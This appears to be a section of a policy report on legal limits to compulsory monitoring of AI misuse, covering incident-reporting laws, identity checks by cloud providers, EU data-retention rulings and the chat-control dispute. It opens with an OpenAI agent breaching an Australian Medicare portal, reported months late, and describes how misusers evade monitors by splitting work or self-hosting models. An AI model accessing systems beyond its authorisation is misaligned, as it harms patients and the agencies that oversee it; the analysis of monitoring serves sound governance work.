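In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

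Privacy law probably doesn't explain this delay, because OpenAI could have told the government which portal its agent had entered, when and how, without naming any patients. Australia's data breach law generally requires the organisation that holds the personal information to notify people of a breach. An agency can't assess a breach or warn patients until it knows about it, so it depends on whoever discovers the breach first to tell it.

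How much OpenAI's judgment was to blame for the delay depends on when it learned what the agent had done. If its staff knew in June, they waited about three months to send a warning that didn't need to include personal data. If they discovered the breach only in September, the delay came from weak monitoring of the agent. Some governments now require frontier developers to report serious incidents by a deadline (see "Proposals for compulsory monitoring and the legal limits on them").

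## Proposals for compulsory monitoring and the legal limits on them

A law can require an AI company to report incidents it knows about or to actively look for misuse. The EU, California and New York have adopted reporting duties for developers of the most capable models, but none of these laws expressly orders a company to read its customers' prompts. Researchers have proposed schemes that would go further, most of which would rely on the cloud companies that rent out computing power.

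### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but they can choose which safeguards to use.

A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report on an incident: two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days after a death, and 15 days after other serious harm to health or property. The code lists monitoring inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, and privacy-preserving logs as one way to track a model after release, but companies can use other methods.

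The AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software. These systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the records for at least six months. The logs are meant to trace faults and risks in the system, and the act does not require them to contain every prompt. The EU has postponed the start of these rules.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

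California's definition covers few of the cases in earlier sections. Harm from misuse generally counts only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people, would not have qualified, and neither, probably, would the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which injured nobody.

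A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To determine whether it needs a licence, a data centre company must know who its customers are and how much computing they use, but not what they type.

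| Rule | What it requires | Does it require reading prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Risk reduction and incident reports | No, though a provider may choose to |
| EU code of practice | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days | No, but it lists monitoring as an option |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
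| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Licences that depend on who uses the computing power | No |

A company can report only the incidents it notices. If a provider keeps no record of a customer's prompts, it may never learn of an incident that it would have had to report.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

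Banks must verify who their customers are, a practice known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require the same of companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. A cloud company would check a customer's incorporation papers and the names, birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of its owners and key staff. It would also ask what the computing power was for, watch for unexpected changes in use, and report high-risk customers to the government.

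The scheme would apply only to customers above a computing threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at the amount used to train models like GPT-4. Training at that scale cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have reached the threshold in 2023. The cloud company could work out how much computing a customer used from the chip-hours it already bills for, without seeing any code or data.

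*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies, which would also secure AI systems against theft, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. The paper argues that a cloud company can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one. To check anything more detailed, such as which data went into a model, the company would need access to the customer's files or new forms of confidential computing.

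Neither proposal would catch someone who uses Claude to write ransomware. Egan and Heim excluded running finished models from their scheme, and Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell access to a ready-made model. Extending the checks to such services would be difficult because, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a company training a large model is easy to identify and commits to a long job, whereas API requests are small, numerous and often generated by software.

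In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025). In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

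### The privacy objection and the replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation opposed the Commerce Department's plan, warning in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that scans of identity documents would give hackers a new target. Cloud companies would probably have to collect the scans from Americans too, since a foreign customer could otherwise claim to be American.

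ITIF also argued that the plan conflicted with other laws. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act stops companies from disclosing customer records unless an exception applies, and ITIF found none that did. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) raised the same problem under the Stored Communications Act, which is part of that law. ITIF expected the EU to act against the plan because *Schrems II* had already made European regulators wary of American access to Europeans' data.

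The papers by Egan, Heim and their co-authors came out before ITIF's comments but answer part of its objection. A high threshold limits the checks to a few large companies, whose banks already hold the same information. The cloud company also doesn't look at the customer's work, which protects trade secrets, but directors' home addresses and passport numbers still end up in another database.

Congress could resolve the American legal conflict simply by writing an exception, which the Commerce Department could not create by itself. The European conflict is harder to resolve because an American duty does not count as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR. The EU would need its own statute, as it has for identity checks by banks. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries joining, partly because customers could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

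*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) overstates the privacy objection to identity checks when it cites ITIF for the claim that they have been "deemed incompatible" with privacy rules. ITIF was predicting how courts and regulators would react to one American proposal. Banks already check their customers' identities, which shows that privacy law can accommodate such a duty if a statute sets its limits.

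ITIF's practical criticism is more persuasive. The criminals the government most wants to find will use stolen cards, shell companies or accounts bought from someone else. IST (2024), a security think tank, also doubted that identity checks deter abuse. It saw more potential in the draft rule's option to exempt cloud companies that have a good programme against abuse. Industry groups including CCIA (2024) added that cloud companies would have to report information about customers' AI training that the companies don't readily have.

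Banking offers some evidence that compulsory reporting can work and that it can be evaded. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. Customers responded by splitting payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to similarly divide projects among several cloud companies, which would have to share information to detect it.

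ITIF also points out that a bank's report is useful because the bank sees the transaction, while a cloud company usually can't see what its customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic do see the content when a customer uses their models without special protection, so suspicious-activity reports would suit them better than they would suit a company that only rents out chips.

### Monitoring at the cloud level

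Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider two more ways cloud companies could look for misuse.

A cloud company could monitor for unusual computing use without reading any content. Using AI to search large amounts of code for security flaws, for example, may cause a spike in computing that software could flag. But the authors doubt that such use will remain unusual enough to stand out, and a legitimate security firm would cause the same spike.

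The company could also check content when customers use a hosted model. Software would keep and inspect a log only when a very accurate classifier indicated a particular danger, such as work on a pathogen. Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising when combined. For example, a flagged prompt and a computing spike from the same account might justify opening its log, unless the company had already verified that the customer did such work legitimately. But they question whether content monitoring on the required scale would be legal or commercially viable.

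A stricter law could ban zero data retention (ZDR) and require every provider to keep a misuse log of all prompts. That would stop an attacker from choosing an account that keeps no history. India's one-year retention duty, due to start in 2027, does not require anyone to search the logs for misuse.

The most far-reaching option is a shared or state-run inspection point that receives prompts from several providers. It could connect the parts of a misuse campaign spread across Anthropic's own API, Amazon and Google. But anyone who broke into its database would get the records of every participating provider. Egan and Heim, Heim and colleagues, and Goemans and colleagues do not go this far and leave the inspection to companies.

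Independent audits could check that providers take misuse seriously, which is one aim of a state-run inspection point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts get secure access to a company's confidential information, sometimes through AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. Auditors would not need to collect everyone's prompts to test whether a monitor catches staged attacks, but they could not link one attacker's accounts at different companies.

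### What the Court of Justice says about keeping everyone's data

Any European law that made prompt logs compulsory would have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's Court of Justice has applied the Charter strictly to laws that make companies keep data about all their users.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court annulled an EU directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where for six months to two years. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to serious crime, and did too little to limit the authorities' access to the records. In *Tele2* (2016), the Court held that national governments could not require such general retention to fight crime either. They could require companies to keep data on particular groups or places if objective evidence linked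 them to serious crime, and a court or independent authority normally had to approve access in advance.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) set out what governments may still order:

- General retention for a limited period, if the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable.
- Retention of everybody's IP addresses for a limited period, to fight serious crime.
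- Rapid preservation of existing records that may help investigate a serious crime, often called a "quick freeze".

These cases concerned metadata, but a prompt log contains the text itself. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found that the directive did not violate the essence of the right to privacy because it did not give access to the content of communications. A year later, in the first *Schrems* case, it held that a law giving authorities general access to content does violate that essence. No public interest can justify that, so a state-run monitoring point that received everyone's prompts would probably be unlawful even if it caught many criminals.

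In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also rejected general retention duties for companies that host online content, relying on the GDPR and the Charter. This weakens any argument by a government that prompts are different because they aren't messages to another person. The Court objected to storing data about everyone in case some of it proved useful, and a compulsory 30-day log of all prompts would do the same.

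A compulsory real-time classifier is easier to defend because it doesn't have to store anything, but it still faces legal limits. The French law in *La Quadrature du Net* also made telecoms companies run automated analysis of all users' traffic to look for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this only during a serious threat to national security, and required a person to re-examine each hit before the authorities took action against anyone. A government might be able to cite such a threat to justify compulsory checks for requests about nerve agents, but it could hardly do so for romance scams.

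In *Tele2*, the Court also required the retained data to stay in the EU. If the same condition applied to prompts, providers could not move a compulsory European log to California to compare it with American records, so the law would create the regional split that weakens detection.

These judgments limit what governments may order, whereas a log that Anthropic chooses to keep must pass the GDPR's tests. A provider may therefore be free to keep a 30-day log that a government could not lawfully require.

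### Whether the ban on general monitoring duties covers AI services

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids governments from imposing a general duty on "intermediary services" to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for illegal activity. Intermediary services include internet access companies, hosting services and search engines.

Cloud companies that store customers' data are clearly hosting services, so the ban protects them from a general duty to search that data. Chatbots are harder to classify. A hosting service stores information that its users provide. This definition fits saved conversations and uploaded files reasonably well, but not the model's answers, which the provider's own system writes. The AI Act's recitals state that an AI system can be an intermediary service or part of one, and give the example of a chatbot that searches the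 web. A company could therefore be protected for its search function and stored files, but not for the answers its model generates.

The ban on general monitoring does not prevent specific monitoring duties. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal. By analogy, a court might order an AI provider to look for a known jailbreak text, but an order to look for anything that might be fraud would be too general.

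The ban is also only ordinary legislation, so the EU could amend it or make an exception for AI, but it could not change the Charter in the same way. The Court's case law on privacy would still apply even if every chatbot fell outside the DSA.

### The dispute over scanning private messages

The EU has spent more than four years negotiating a law, which critics call "chat control", on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. While negotiations continued, a temporary exemption from the EU's confidentiality rules let companies scan voluntarily.

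Parliament rejected an extension of the ePrivacy exemption for detecting child sexual abuse by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, as reported in Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. The Council adopted a new exemption on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection* (2026). The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages.

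The recitals of the new exemption, the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), acknowledge that even voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users. They add that the exemption lifts the confidentiality rules but provides no legal ground for processing, so a company still needs one under the GDPR. According to the recitals, companies should delete data immediately if they find nothing suspicious, and within 12 months of detection if they do. Text-scanning software should detect suspicious patterns without being able to deduce what a message is about. A misuse classifier for prompts could not meet that condition, because it has to understand a request to judge whether the request is dangerous.

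The Council and Parliament disagree about whether the permanent law should let services choose to scan all users or require them to scan only suspects, Meister (2026) reported in June in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. Parliament insists on targeted searches approved by a judge, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that at least nine governments want services to be free to look for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse, while other governments would allow less.

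The two sides had seemed to agree to exclude encrypted messages. But in a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which chairs the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German bar association fears this could permit scanning on a user's phone before a message is encrypted.

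Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a prompt agreement, according to O’Keeffe (2026) in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. Negotiators had not reached a deal by early December, and their next session was due on 8 December.

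The disagreement about grooming is the most relevant to AI. Software can find a known image by comparing it with a list, but it has to infer grooming from the conversation, just as it would have to infer fraud or an attempt to build a weapon. In amendments to the temporary rules, the European Parliament wanted to allow searches for grooming only after a user or a trusted body had reported a specific case. If lawmakers can't agree on broader searches for one of the gravest crimes, a general duty to search prompts for every kind of misuse has little chance of becoming law.

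### What a targeted law could authorise

A narrower law could still help providers, because EU or national law can remove several of the GDPR's obstacles to voluntary monitoring by authorising the processing. A statute that orders a specific check creates a "legal obligation" under Article 6. It can also provide the substantial public interest that Article 9 requires for sensitive data, permit records of suspected crimes under Article 10, and authorise automated decisions under Article 22. The statute must give these authorisations explicitly and include safeguards. The exemption for message scanning only partly meets these requirements.

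To survive in court, such a law would need to name a few severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. It could then:

1. authorise automated checks for those harms, without requiring providers to store every prompt;
2. let providers keep flagged prompts and the conversation around them for a fixed period;
3. require a person to review a flag before the provider closes an account or tells the police;
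4. let a judge order a provider to preserve one account's records, including future prompts from a customer with ZDR.

It could also require a fuller log for a small group of users, such as those with access to a model that has weaker safeguards against cyberattacks. The Court has not ruled on targeting by model, but such a log would cover far fewer people than one for all ChatGPT users and would have a clear reason.

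This design is weak against campaigns in which every request looks harmless, because it keeps little evidence of them (see "Running the monitor where the customer keeps the data"). The law could let providers briefly keep scores without the text, but they would still have to show that they need everyone's scores.

Compulsory searches raise a different problem in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not by private companies. Lu warns that a cloud company may become the government's agent if it monitors customers without a purpose of its own. A law that ordered OpenAI to search every chat could therefore turn a lawful private check into a warrantless government search. The law on child abuse material avoids this problem because it doesn't require companies to search for such material.

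Lu thinks the US government could probably require cloud companies to report objective figures, such as how much computing a customer used. Forcing them to decrypt data might be an unconstitutional search, and making them build decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment's ban on compelled speech. A law that required providers to be able to read logs protected by a customer's own keys would face both objections.

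### Users who switch to open-weight models

All of these schemes depend on a company that controls the user's access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers doesn't go through such a company, and can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

The alternative is becoming more attractive. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, and users can narrow the gap by using more computing power for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a model with four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) perform about as well as o3-mini, a much larger OpenAI reasoning model. Some capable models are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

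Renting chips to run such a model would rarely trigger an identity check aimed at training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ calculations to generate it. An attacker who generates ten million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million words, therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations, one five-millionth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A threshold low enough to catch the attacker would also catch ordinary companies and students.

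Strict monitoring could also drive away honest customers. A ministry or law firm that can't accept compulsory logging may run its own model instead. If a criminal then steals its login details, no outside provider will see the misuse.

Monitoring hosted models still has value, even though users can avoid it by hosting their own. Self-hosting takes skill and money, and the spies and data thieves in Anthropic's 2026 threat report used Claude although open-weight models were available. But more intrusive monitoring gives users, especially those with the most to hide, more reason to leave hosted models.

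| Proposal | Data needed | Main legal obstacle | Workable form | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Facts about the incident | Few, if the report leaves out customers' text | Short deadlines for serious incidents | Companies report only what they notice, and nobody has to report misuse of a self-hosted model |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Owners' identities, payment details, amount of computing | US limits on disclosing customer records; no EU legal basis for an American duty | A statute in each region, limited to very large customers | Stolen identities; self-hosted models need too little computing to reach the threshold |
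| Monitoring of computing patterns | Chip-hours and timing, linked to an account | Privacy law if the account identifies a person; confidentiality contracts | Automated alerts that lead to questions for the customer | Legitimate heavy users look the same; misses models on privately owned chips |
| Cloud-level content checks | Prompts and outputs | The DSA's ban on general monitoring duties; professional secrecy | Checks on hosted models for a few severe harms, keeping only what is flagged | Misses harmless-looking requests and self-hosted models |
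| Compulsory log of all prompts | Everyone's text and account data | The Charter and the data-retention cases | Logs for named accounts or specially restricted models | Loses the history of everyone else; attackers can switch to self-hosted models |
| Shared or state-run inspection point | Prompts from several companies | General access to content violates the essence of the right to privacy | Companies keep the text and exchange limited warnings; auditors test their monitors | Weaker links between companies, and no records from self-hosted models |
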